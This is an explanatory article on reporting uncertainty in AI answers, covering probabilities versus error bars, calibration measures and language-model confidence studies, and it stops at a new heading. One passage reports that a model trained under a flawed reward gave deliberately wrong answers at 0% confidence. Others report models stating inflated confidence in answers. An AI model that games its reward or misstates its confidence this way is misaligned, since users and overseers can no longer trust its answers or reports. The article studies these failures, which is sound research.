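# Reporting uncertainty in AI answers: probabilities for discrete answers, error bars for numbers

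## Two kinds of answer and two ways to report doubt

A question-answering system may look up an answer in a database, work it out from other facts, or compose it from patterns learned in training. Any of these methods can produce a wrong answer, so some systems also report how uncertain the answer is. They can give a probability that the answer is correct ("Canberra, 95%") or an error bar, which is a range around a number that shows how far off it may be ("63 million, give or take 0.3 million"). Kwabena Nuamah and Alan Bundy, computer scientists at the University of Edinburgh, state that numeric answers need error bars because a probability would not be meaningful for them.

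Suppose a user asks one system for the capital of Australia and for the population of the United Kingdom in 2011.

The capital of Australia is Canberra. If the system answers "Sydney", it is wrong, and it gets no credit for naming a city closer to Canberra than Perth is. The user only needs to know how likely the answer is to be right, so the system can report its doubt as a probability.

An answer about the population, by contrast, can be wrong by a little or a lot. The Office for National Statistics' *2011 Census* (2012) puts the UK's population at 63,182,000 on 27 March 2011. Taken literally, an answer of "63 million" is wrong by 182,000 people, but hardly anyone would mind an error of about 0.3%. An answer of "6.3 million" is useless. Marking answers only as right or wrong would treat these two the same. Asking how far off each might be distinguishes them, and a system can answer that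 question with an error bar.

Even the official figure is an estimate. The census missed some people, so the census offices surveyed a sample of areas to estimate how many, and adjusted the totals. The figure also depends on the definition of a "usual resident", which excluded a visitor who had come for eight months but included somebody with a permanent UK address who had gone abroad for eight months. For England and Wales alone, the Office for National Statistics (2012) gave its estimate of 56.1 million an error bar of 85,000 either way (0.15%), with 95% confidence.

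A *discrete answer* is one of a set of distinct alternatives and is either right or wrong, like the name of a capital or a yes or no. An *estimated quantity* is a numeric answer that can be nearer to or further from the truth, like a population or a weight. An *exact number* is written in digits but is either right or wrong, like the product of two integers or the year of a treaty. A pupil who dates the Treaty of Versailles to 1918 is wrong, even though the date is only a year off. Doubt about an exact number should therefore be reported in the same way as doubt about a discrete answer. Whether a near miss would be useful to the person asking is a better test of which report to use than whether the answer contains digits.

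### Probability, spread and the Gaussian curve

Nothing about the capital of Australia is random, so a probability for the answer "Canberra" measures a degree of belief, meaning how strongly the available evidence supports that answer. For example, someone whose degree of belief in "Canberra" is 95% should regard 95 pence as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the answer is Canberra and nothing otherwise.

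In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) asked readers for the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of π. The digit has a fixed value that does not depend on chance. A reader who has not computed it will still give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10, having no reason to favour any of them. The digit is an exact number, so a probability can make sense for a numeric answer too.

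A *probability distribution* shows how belief divides among all the possible answers. For a discrete answer, it is a list of probabilities that add up to 100%: Canberra 95%, Sydney 4%, Melbourne 1%. An estimated quantity has too many possible values to list, so its distribution is usually drawn as a curve over the number line. The area under the curve between two values is the probability that the true value lies between them. The curve is high over the values that seem plausible and falls away on either side.

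Two numbers summarise such a distribution. The *mean*, written μ, is its average, with each value weighted by its probability. The *standard deviation*, written σ, measures how widely the values spread around the mean. For a list of values x<sub>i</sub> with probabilities p<sub>i</sub>, the formulas are

μ = Σ p<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub> and σ = √( Σ p<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub> − μ)² ).

If a system divides its belief equally among 62, 63 and 64 million, the mean is 63 million. The distances from the mean are 1, 0 and 1 million. Their squares average two thirds, and the square root of that is about 0.82, so the standard deviation is about 0.82 million. If the candidates were 53, 63 and 73 million, the mean would be the same but the standard deviation would be ten times as large. A mean on its own is therefore an incomplete report, because it gives the system's best guess without showing how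 much doubt there is about it.

The *Gaussian curve*, also called the normal distribution or bell curve, is a symmetrical hump fully determined by its mean and standard deviation. About 68% of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean, about 95% within two, and about 99.7% within three. If a Gaussian is a fair description of the doubt, a reader can work out the probability of any range from the mean and standard deviation alone.

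Nuamah and Bundy (2018) used the UK population as an example in *Calculating Error Bars on Inferences from Web Data*. They took an answer of 63 million with a standard deviation of 0.5% of that figure, or about 0.32 million. Assuming a Gaussian distribution, there is a 68.27% probability that the population lies between 62.68 and 63.32 million. The official figure of 63.18 million falls within this range. An error bar of one standard deviation on each side should miss the true value nearly a third of the time, so a single miss would not have proved the method faulty.

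### Calibration

A reported probability is useful only if it is related to how often the system is right. *Calibration* is the agreement between the two. For example, a system might answer ten questions about capital cities and give each answer a probability of 80%. If eight answers are right, the probabilities match the record. If only five are right, the system is overconfident, and a user who relied on the 80% took more risk than they knew. If all ten are right, the system is underconfident, and the user does some needless checking.

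When the probabilities differ from question to question, the comparison is made separately for each group of answers with the same probability. About nine in ten of the answers given 90% should be right, and about half of those given 50%. A single answer can't show whether its probability was right. "Canberra, 95%" names the correct city, but 95% could still be too high or too low.

Ten questions are too few to judge calibration with confidence. A system whose answers each have an 80% chance of being right will score exactly eight out of ten only about 30% of the time, and scores of seven and nine are also common. A score of five or lower would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, so it is a good reason to doubt the 80% figure. Serious tests of calibration use hundreds or thousands of questions.

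Good calibration also doesn't require knowledge. A program that guesses remote digits of π and assigns 10% to every guess will be right about one time in ten, so it is very well calibrated even though it has no information about the digits. Users want a system that is often right and gives its reliable answers higher probabilities than its doubtful ones.

Error bars allow the same kind of check. If a system answers ten population questions and draws a 68% bar around each figure, about seven of the bars should contain the true population. Bars that contain it only three times in ten are too narrow, and bars that always contain it are probably too wide.

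Much of the current interest in calibration concerns language models. A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word, and it answers a question by producing one word after another. A user can ask it to give its confidence along with the answer. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) groups this approach under "verbalized" methods and carries it out with one call to the model per question.

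### The rule and where it came from

Nuamah and Bundy's rule comes from FRANK, the Functional Reasoner for Acquiring New Knowledge. This system retrieves facts from online databases and combines them to reach answers that no database holds, such as a country's population in a future year. *Explainable Inference in the FRANK Query Answering System* (Nuamah and Bundy, 2020) states the rule in one sentence. FRANK returns an error bar instead of a probability for "numeric answers, for which a probability would not be meaningful". This is because any exact population figure has almost no chance of being correct.

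The Edinburgh group had reached this position in stages. Bundy's earlier system GORT solved "guesstimation" problems, such as what area of solar panels would meet the UK's electricity demand. Bundy, Sasnauskas and Chan (2013) described its lessons in *Solving Guesstimation Problems Using the Semantic Web* and told developers to "own up to uncertainty". GORT accordingly displayed each result with an interval around it, which could be very wide. In one example, the interval runs from 2 × 10<sup>8</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>12</sup>, a factor of 15,000.

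Two years later, the plan for FRANK's first version instead attached probabilities to numbers. In *Using Rich Inference to Find Novel Answers to Questions*, Nuamah, Bundy and Lucas (2015) sketched how a system might predict the UK's population in 2021 from past figures. Their diagram shows probabilities for the past figures (0.9 for 56.40 million, for instance), and when several databases give different values, the system picks the most probable one. This treats a population much like a discrete answer, such as the name of a capital.

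By 2018 the group had dropped that idea. Nuamah and Bundy now called probabilities "a natural way to assign uncertainty to answers" for discrete results, such as a capital city, but "uninformative" for continuous quantities and for those that people usually treat as continuous, such as populations. Bundy, Nuamah and Lucas (2018) wrote in *Automated Reasoning in the Age of the Internet* that probabilities "do not work" for numerical results.

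These wordings differ slightly in strength and scope. Calling a probability uninformative is a milder criticism than calling it meaningless. A forecast that it will rain somewhere on Earth tomorrow has a clear meaning and a probability very close to 100%, but it helps nobody. The 2020 sentence covers "numeric answers", which on a plain reading includes exact numbers, while the 2018 version covers only quantities that are continuous or nearly so. The example of the digit of π supports the narrower version. A probability of 1/10 describes a guess at that digit very well, whereas "four, give or take three" would wrongly suggest that a near miss has some value.

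*Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* uses the same methods to measure uncertainty for every kind of final answer, which its instructions allow to be a "short phrase, named entity, date, number, or title". A probability is sensible even for a number that the model takes from the paragraphs it is given and has to rely on, because the number either matches the text or doesn't. Under the 2020 wording, though, using the same methods would be a mistake whenever the answer was a number.

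The two papers from 2018 describe how to calculate error bars for numeric answers, and both leave doubt about non-numeric answers to future work. At that point, the group recommended probabilities as the natural way to report doubt about discrete answers but had not built them into its system.

### How other systems reported doubt

In 2018, Nuamah and Bundy also reviewed 20 question-answering systems built by other developers. Some turned questions into SPARQL, a language for querying databases of linked facts, and others relied on language processing or neural networks. Nine of the 20 gave no measure of uncertainty, seven gave a ranking score, and four gave a probability.

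The three figures add up to 20, so Nuamah and Bundy found no system in the set that put an error bar on a number. They chose the systems and named only a few of them, so the count shows only roughly what was common at the time and can't be used to calculate percentages for the whole field. Error bars on computed answers did exist elsewhere. For example, some database programs saved time by examining only a sample of the records and returned an estimate of the sampling error with the result.

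A ranking score puts candidate answers in order, but it is easy to mistake for a probability. Many systems generate several candidates, score each one, and show the user the one with the highest score. For the Australian question, the scores might be 8.2 for Canberra, 6.9 for Sydney and 2.1 for Melbourne. Doubling all three would leave the order unchanged, so the 8.2 has no fixed meaning as a chance of being right. It could accompany an answer that is nearly certain or one that is only slightly more likely than not to be right, and an 8.2 on another question might mean something different.

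The score does not work as an error bar either. If the candidates for the UK's population are 63 million with a score of 8.2 and 56 million with a score of 6.9, the user learns only that the system ranks 63 million higher. The scores are not in units of people, and the user cannot tell from them whether the true figure is likely to be within a hundred thousand of 63 million or within ten million of it. Nuamah and Bundy also complained that a user who sees such a score beside an answer cannot easily tell what it means for that answer.

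A developer can partly fix this by counting how often past answers with a score of around 8 were right and reporting that share instead of the score. If the share is 85%, the user sees "Canberra, 85%", which is a probability, and developers can test its calibration on later questions. For the population, the same fix would produce "63 million, 85%", and the user would still have to guess how close an estimate had to be to count as right.

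## What a probability says about a discrete answer, and how language models produce one

The 85% in "Canberra, 85%" is a *stated confidence*, the probability a system gives that its answer is correct. For a discrete answer, this number covers all the doubt about whether that answer is correct, but not which other answers are likely if it is wrong.

### One probability or a whole distribution

Suppose a car won't start because exactly one of three parts has failed, and its owner asks two systems for the cause. Both answer "the battery, 60%". System A assigns 38% to the starter motor and 2% to the fuel pump, while System B assigns 20% to each.

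An owner who sees only the 60% can't tell the two apart. That doesn't matter if the only decision is whether to try a new battery first, but it matters for other decisions. A mechanic with room for two spare parts has a 98% chance of bringing the right one if A's figures are accurate, and an 80% chance if B's are. If the battery turns out to be fine, the starter motor's probability rises to 38/40, or 95%, on A's figures, while the two remaining parts are at 50% each on B's.

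The full distribution is therefore the better report when the options are few enough to list, but open questions usually have too many. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that listing and scoring every possible answer is generally impractical for a language model that reasons at length before it answers. Most research deals with one answer and one stated confidence.

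### Scoring stated confidence

The usual single-number measure of calibration is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. A tester sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, typically ten bins that are each ten percentage points wide. For each bin the tester works out the average stated confidence and the share of answers that were right. ECE is the average gap between the two, with each bin counting in proportion to the number of answers in it:

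ECE = Σ<sub>m</sub> (n<sub>m</sub> / N) × |acc<sub>m</sub> − conf<sub>m</sub>|

Here N is the total number of answers, n<sub>m</sub> is the number in bin m, and acc<sub>m</sub> and conf<sub>m</sub> are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin.

Suppose a system answers 100 questions. It states 90% for 60 of its answers, and 48 of those (80%) are right. It states 60% for the other 40, and 26 of those (65%) are right. The gaps are 10 and 5 points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points. Subtracting overall accuracy (74%) from average confidence (78%) would give only 4 points, because underconfidence in the 60% group cancels some of the overconfidence in the 90% group. The subtraction is still useful because it shows whether the system is overconfident or underconfident overall, which ECE doesn't.

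The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the stated confidence q<sub>i</sub> and the outcome a<sub>i</sub>, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> (q<sub>i</sub> − a<sub>i</sub>)²

Suppose a model gives two right answers, with stated probabilities of 90% and 80%, and two wrong answers, with stated probabilities of 90% and 30%. Counting right as 1 and wrong as 0, the squared distances between the probabilities and the outcomes are 0.01, 0.04, 0.81 and 0.09. They average to about 0.24, and a lower average is better. The wrong answer given at 90% accounts for most of the total.

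Squaring the distance has a useful consequence. Suppose a system believes its answer has probability p of being right, and it reports q. The outcome will be 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so the system's expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The report q appears only in the first term, which is never negative and is zero when q = p. The system therefore gets its best expected score by reporting its actual probability, p. With p = 0.7, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, reporting 90% gives 0.25, and reporting 100% gives 0.30. Any scoring method with this property is a *proper scoring rule*. The plain distance |q − a| is not a proper scoring rule. Its expected value is p + q(1 − 2p), so a system with p = 0.7 would minimize its expected penalty by reporting 100%.

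ECE has a different weakness. A system can score perfectly on it without being informative, like the program that guesses digits of π. If a system is right on 70 of 100 questions and always states 70%, its base rate, all its answers fall in one bin and its ECE is zero. Another system with 70 right answers might state 90% for 60 answers (54 right) and 40% for the other 40 (16 right). Its ECE is also zero, but its Brier score is 0.15, against 0.21 for the system that always states the base rate. Because of this weakness, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, also measure how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

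Many papers add a third measure, AUROC, which depends only on how the stated confidences rank the answers, not on their calibration. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A system that always states 70% scores 0.5, the same as assigning confidence at random. The more informative system scores 0.79.

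### Four ways to get a probability from a language model

A language model already computes a different kind of probability. It writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In a multiple-choice quiz, a developer can stop the model just before it answers and read off the *token probabilities* for the letters A to D. Suppose these are 54%, 27%, 6% and 3%, with the remaining 10% on tokens that aren't option letters. Dividing each by their sum of 90% gives 60%, 30%, 6.7% and 3.3%, so one short run yields a full distribution over the four options.

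The method works less well for longer answers, because the model assigns probabilities to words. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are the same answer, but the model splits the probability between them. Reasoning causes a worse problem, because once a model has written that the answer must be C, the letter C is almost certain to follow, whether or not C is right. Damani and colleagues tested a model that reasons before answering. Its accuracy was 63%, and its token probabilities had an ECE of 36 points.

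Token probabilities can become less reliable after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after this training on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The ECE of the option letters ranged from about 4 to 10 points before the training, and from 11 to 42 afterwards in the chat format that ordinary users see. On average, accuracy rose by about 5 points and ECE by about 16.

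Another approach is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. Models usually choose tokens with some randomness, so repeated runs can differ. The developer collects, say, 20 answers and groups them by meaning, so that "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as the same answer. If 15 answers mean Canberra, 4 Sydney and 1 Melbourne, the shares are 75%, 20% and 5%.

The grouping can also use the model's own probabilities. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) draws 20 samples per question and adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group. With one Llama model, more than 70% of the groups had a total below 0.1, and the method discards these as noise. It doesn't rescale the totals to 100%, because that would make one guess look likely even when the model spreads its answers over many unlikely guesses.

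Some studies summarize the shares as a single number using *entropy*, which is low when the answers concentrate on one option and high when they spread evenly. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) runs each question 20 times on most of its models and defines confidence as one minus the entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1. For the broken car, with three possible answers, this formula gives system A 0.32 and system B 0.14, a difference that "60%" alone doesn't show. But neither figure is the probability that the answer is right, and the clinical paper treats its own figure as a measure of stability. Stability is limited evidence that an answer is right, because a model that has absorbed a common misconception may repeat it 20 times out of 20.

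A developer can also show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true, and read off the probability of the token "true". Researchers call this P(True). It avoids the problem of wording, since every way of saying "Canberra" leads to the same yes-or-no question. The developer still needs access to token probabilities, which many commercial services restrict or withhold.

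Asking for a percentage works with any model that can hold a conversation. The developer instructs the model to give its answer and then the probability that the answer is correct, or a probability for each option. Alternatively, the model chooses from words ranging from "very low" to "very high", which the developer converts to numbers. The model generates the percentage as text, and nothing in the process ties it to the token probabilities or to how often the model would repeat the answer.

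Comparisons of these methods disagree. For the six assistant models on MMLU, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' figures average to an ECE of 22 points for option letters, 29 for P(True) and 61 for percentages. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found percentages slightly better calibrated than token probabilities for the three models where they could compare the two. Differences in how the models were asked for percentages probably explain most of the disagreement. Michael and colleagues generally had each model divide 100% among the options in a single reply. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each of the four options separately and scored all four replies. Only one option in four is right, so a model that replied "90%" every time would have an ECE of 65 points, close to the 61 they observed. Option letters can't all get high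 probabilities, because the probabilities must add up to 100%.

### Eleven models on five sets of questions

Michael and colleagues ran the broadest of these stated-confidence tests. They registered their plan in advance and gave the same questions to 11 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and six were chat models. On four of the five discrete question sets, each model reasoned briefly, chose an answer and stated its confidence. On the fifth, HaluEval, each model received an answer, correct about half the time, and stated only the probability that it was correct.

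The researchers kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which cut the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. They also dropped 54 replies in which a model hedged with something like "maybe", because they had set no rule for scoring them.

Across all questions, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. Those averages include a sixth set, LifeEval, which asks for ages at death, so its answers are numerical estimates. The table gives the unweighted average over the 11 models for each discrete set, calculated from each model's figures.

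| Question set | Task | Questions | Right | Stated confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school entrance test | 86 | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| HaluEval | Judging a ready-made answer | 1,790 | 52% | 69% | +17 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 2,503 | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| SciQ | Multiple-choice science | 995 | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Questions about a reading passage | 173 | 94% | 82% | −12 |

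The models were overconfident on the harder sets and underconfident on the two easiest. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues say this happens because confidence responds to difficulty less than accuracy does. In the table, accuracy ranges over 44 points and confidence over only 23. Confidence that varies less than accuracy tends to be too high where accuracy is low and too low where accuracy is high.

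The logic puzzles show that difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. Four of the 11 models (DeepSeek-R1, o3, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash) solved 95% or more of them and stated 94% confidence on average, so their confidence was about right. The other seven solved 37% and stated 78% confidence, which made them overconfident by 41 points. The average overconfidence for all 11 models, 25 points, is not close to either group's figure.

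For the same reason, a developer can't fix these models by subtracting 9 points from every stated probability. That would improve calibration on trivia but worsen it on the reading questions. Even a single model can need opposite corrections on different tasks. GPT-4o was right on 36% of the logic puzzles, where its stated confidence was 86%, and on 93% of the reading questions, where its stated confidence was 79%.

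### The same answer from the model and from the user

A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, each labeled as coming from the user or the assistant (the model itself). Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used these labels to test whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. For every MMLU question, they placed each of the four options in the assistant's turn, as if the model had chosen it, and then in the user's turn. Each time, they asked how likely the answer was to be correct.

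Averaged over the six open models, confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by 16 points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with words. ECE also rose, by 10, 18 and 26 points. In a repeat with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, confidence rose by 8, 11 and 22 points, so the effect isn't limited to small open models.

Only one of a question's four options can be right, so the confidence assigned to them should add up to 100%. The totals ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on the method, when the answers were in the assistant's turn, and from 135% to 243% when they were in the user's turn.

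This result is surprising because chat models are known for agreeing with their users. The researchers suggest that a model treats the presence of an answer in its own turn as evidence for that answer, because it would be unlikely to have given it without good reason. That inference was unsound in this experiment, because the experimenters had inserted the answers and three in four were wrong. The effect also appeared when they removed the list of options, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose answers are exact numbers.

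This may also be relevant to the HaluEval row in the table. Michael and colleagues told each model that the ready-made answer was its own earlier answer, which could have raised its confidence.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose that developers take the model's answer, present it in a new conversation as the user's suggestion, and ask for the model's confidence there. This reduces overconfidence without retraining, although totals of 135% and more show that much of it remains.

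### Confidence that clusters at a few values

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that six recent models mostly used two or three percentages, though they could state any whole number from 0 to 100. They tested GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and four open models on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. For each model, the three most frequent values made up between 78% and 92% of all replies. Gemini stated exactly 100% on 68% of the questions, but only 79% of those answers were right. GPT-5.2 most often stated 95%, and 85% of those answers were right.

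A developer could fix Gemini's calibration on similar questions by relabeling its "100%" as "79%", just as one can relabel a ranking score. But two thirds of the answers would then have the same stated probability, so the system would be almost like one that always states its base rate. Clustering also makes ECE less reliable, because most of the bins are almost empty and the result depends on a few comparisons.

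When Dai and Wang asked models to rate their confidence from 60 to 100 instead of 0 to 100, the replies stayed bunched near the top, which suggests that the models were producing familiar round numbers and paying little attention to the ends of the scale. A scale from 0 to 20 helped a little. It raised GPT-5.2 from 0.92 to 0.95 and Gemini from 0.74 to 0.79 on a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, where 1 means that confidence uses all the information available.

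There are some signs that newer models state their confidence more accurately. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had models judge whether texts were faithful to their sources. The stated confidence of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the accuracy of their verdicts better than that of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The test covered only one type of question under one set of instructions, and Dai and Wang found two of the same newer models clearly overconfident on general quizzes. All of these commercial models came out before the second half of 2026, so the results may not hold for their successors.

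### Training a model to state what it believes

Developers commonly improve a model's reasoning by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The standard reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess scores the same as a sound solution, and a wrong answer gets 0 whether it was given confidently or hesitantly.

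Damani and colleagues added a Brier term. If a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

R = a − (q − a)².

A right answer at 90% earns 0.99. A wrong answer at 90% costs 0.81, and a wrong answer at 10% costs only 0.01.

Under this reward, a model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. For an answer with probability p of being right, the best report is q = p, as before, and the expected Brier penalty is then p(1 − p). The expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which increases with p. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0% gets a reward of exactly 0, which is less than the expected reward for any honest attempt with some chance of success.

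They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. To create uncertainty, they removed some of the necessary paragraphs. With the standard reward, the model got 63.0% right, with an ECE of 37 points and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that stated 100% every time would have the same ECE and AUROC. With the Brier term, accuracy was 62.1% and ECE fell to 3 points.

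That drop is large, but most of the improvement came from removing blanket overconfidence, and a smaller part from telling right answers from wrong ones. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always gave 62.1% as its confidence would have a Brier score of about 0.235. The trained model scored 0.21, with an AUROC of 0.69. On six other question sets not used in training, ECE averaged 21 points, compared with 46 under the standard reward.

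Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards make deliberate mistakes worthwhile. If the Brier term counts twice as much as the correctness term, the expected reward for an honest report is p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below one half. On any question it would probably get wrong, the model does better to give a deliberately wrong answer and state 0% confidence, which earns zero.

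This happened in their experiments with a smaller Qwen model. Training on the Brier term alone drove accuracy to almost zero, with replies such as "Unknown" at 0% confidence. With the double Brier term, accuracy in a version of HotpotQA fell from 21% to 10% on the hard questions, but only from 63% to 53% on the easy ones. Accuracy collapsed completely on one of the two mathematics sets and barely changed on the other, so the faulty incentive doesn't always have this effect. With the single Brier term, accuracy stayed close to that of the standard reward.

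Even the single term can lower accuracy. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on mathematics and found that Damani and colleagues' reward lowered accuracy there by 2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 7 points for a Llama model, compared with the standard reward. The proof that the reward favours correct answers describes the best possible outcome of training, which a particular run may not reach. Lee and Lee's own method has the model report its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. It lowers the reward when the answer is right but the two confidences differ, or when the answer is wrong but confidence in the reasoning is high. For the Llama model, this method recovered more than half of the lost accuracy and reduced ECE on unfamiliar tasks from 28 to 19 points.

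Poor calibration on unfamiliar tasks is a recurring weakness. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) trained a model to state its uncertainty about answers that were already written. The model therefore couldn't raise its reward by making deliberate mistakes, so they could use a Brier reward on its own. On trivia like that used in training, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 42 to 16 points. On school mathematics, it was 32 points before training and 33 after.

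Their alternative uses repeated sampling. They measured how widely a model's answers to each training question varied in meaning, and used known right and wrong answers to convert that spread into a probability of error. They then rewarded the model for stating a figure close to that probability. ECE was 7 points on trivia and 3 on mathematics. The sampling happens only during training, so a user later benefits from it with a single reply. However, the test covered one model and one unfamiliar task.

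Stated confidences can still cluster after all this training. Wang and colleagues examined three open models and found that fewer than 5% of their replies stated a confidence below 50%, even though many of the answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can adjust only the confidence values a model produces, and Wang and colleagues show that the push towards or away from a value is proportional to how often the model already produces it. If "40%" appears once in a thousand attempts, training will rarely reinforce it, even if it would have earned a higher reward.

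One of these models still showed the hard-easy effect after training with the Brier term, even though its reward penalised it. Its accuracy was 39 points lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 10 points lower.

Wang and colleagues tried to fix this by broadening the range of values before reinforcement learning begins. They had the model attempt each training question 50 times and gave each attempt a target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the attempt's own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 30 of the 50 attempts succeed, the success rate is 60%, so the right answers get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. The targets across all 50 attempts still average 60%. They then trained the model on equal numbers of examples at each target level, and had it imitate the reasoning only from attempts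 that succeeded.

Reinforcement learning with the Brier term then reduced expected calibration error (ECE) on mathematics to 9 points, compared with 14 without the preparation. On general questions outside the training material, ECE fell from 31 points to 18, still twice the average overconfidence that Michael and colleagues measured in commercial models with no such training.

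## Why a single probability fails for an estimated quantity

A stated confidence depends on a rule for telling right answers from wrong ones. The rule is obvious for an answer like "Canberra", but an estimate like "63 million" is almost certainly a little off, so someone has to decide how far it may be from the truth and still count as correct. This maximum distance is called the *tolerance*.

In Nuamah and Bundy's example, a system estimates the UK population in 2011. Its estimate is a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 63 million and a standard deviation of 0.32 million, and it answers "63 million". The table gives the probability that this answer is correct to within each of five tolerances. The last column repeats the calculation for a system that gives the same answer with ten times the standard deviation.

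| The answer counts as right if the true figure is | Narrow belief (σ = 0.32 million) | Wide belief (σ = 3.2 million) |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 63,000,000 | about 1 in 800,000 | about 1 in 8 million |
| within 10,000 | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| within 100,000 | 25% | 2.5% |
| within 320,000 | 68% | 8% |
| within 1 million | 99.8% | 25% |

The belief is the same throughout each column, but in the narrow case the probability of being right ranges from almost zero to almost one, depending on the tolerance. A user who sees "63 million, 25%" can't tell whether the system has a narrow belief and a tolerance of 100,000 or a wide belief and a tolerance of a million.

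The Edinburgh group's two papers from 2018 contain four arguments for using error bars for estimated quantities. The first is that an exact figure has almost no chance of being correct. The second is that some figure is certain to be correct, but saying so tells the user nothing. The third is that a population is a vague quantity. The fourth is that a probability doesn't show how far off an answer might be. These arguments differ a good deal in strength, and only the fourth explains why numbers like populations need different treatment from names.

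### Exactly right, or right somewhere

Nuamah and Bundy say the probability that India's population exactly equals the last census count is "effectively zero", and they describe such probabilities as infinitesimal. Strictly, that is true only of a continuous quantity such as a weight, where infinitely many values lie between any two others and each exact value has a probability of zero. A population is a whole number, so the probability is tiny but not zero.

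Even the tiny probability carries some information. For a Gaussian belief that is wide compared with one person, the chance that the best guess is exactly right is about 0.4 divided by the standard deviation in people. Someone who knew this could calculate from "1 in 800,000" that the standard deviation is 320,000, but hardly any user would. Most would take both 1 in 800,000 and 1 in 8 million to mean that the answer is wrong, although the first implies a 95% chance of being within 1% of the truth and the second only a 16% chance. The 2018 paper's word "uninformative" therefore describes these probabilities more fairly than "not meaningful".

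The argument that an exact value has an infinitesimal probability also fails for small counts, because the belief may be spread over only a few values. For example, if a system's belief about the number of pupils in a class has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 1, the answer "25" has about a 38% chance of being exactly right.

Bundy and colleagues point out that the UK is certain to have some population in 2025, so the statement that a population figure exists has a probability of 1. This is true but useless, and the argument doesn't by itself separate numbers from names. Australia is just as certain to have some capital, and "Canberra, 95%" is still a good report.

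The probability that an estimate such as "63 million" is right depends on how much error is allowed. If none is allowed, the probability is 1 in 800,000. If any amount is allowed, it is 100%. Tolerances between these extremes give every probability in between, so the system has to choose a tolerance before it can report a probability, which it doesn't have to do when the answer is a name.

### Why the height of the curve is no substitute

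A developer might try to avoid choosing a tolerance by reporting the height of the belief curve at the answer. This height, called the *probability density*, measures probability per unit along the number line, much as population density measures people per square kilometre.

The peak of a Gaussian curve has a height of

1 / (σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.399 / σ.

Unlike the 95% for Canberra, the peak density depends on the units. It is 1.25 per million people if the standard deviation is written as 0.32 million people, and 0.00000125 per person if it is written as 320,000 people. Both figures describe the same belief, but a user who saw "63 million, 1.25" would wonder how a probability could exceed 100%, and a user who saw "63 million, 0.00000125" would discard the answer.

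Multiplying a density by a width gives a probability. An error of up to 10,000 either way covers a width of 0.02 million, and 0.02 × 1.25 is 0.025, the 2.5% in the table. This shortcut works only for ranges so narrow that the curve is almost flat across them. For an error of up to a million either way, it would give 2 × 1.25, or 250%, whereas the actual area under the curve is 99.8%. In either case, the developer still has to choose a tolerance, because the tolerance sets the width.

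Densities are still useful for comparing candidates. Under the narrow belief, the curve is about 1.65 times as high at 63 million as at 63.32 million, whether the axis is in people or in millions. But the user can't tell from a density, just as they can't from a ranking score, how likely the top candidate is to be close to the true value.

### Vague quantities

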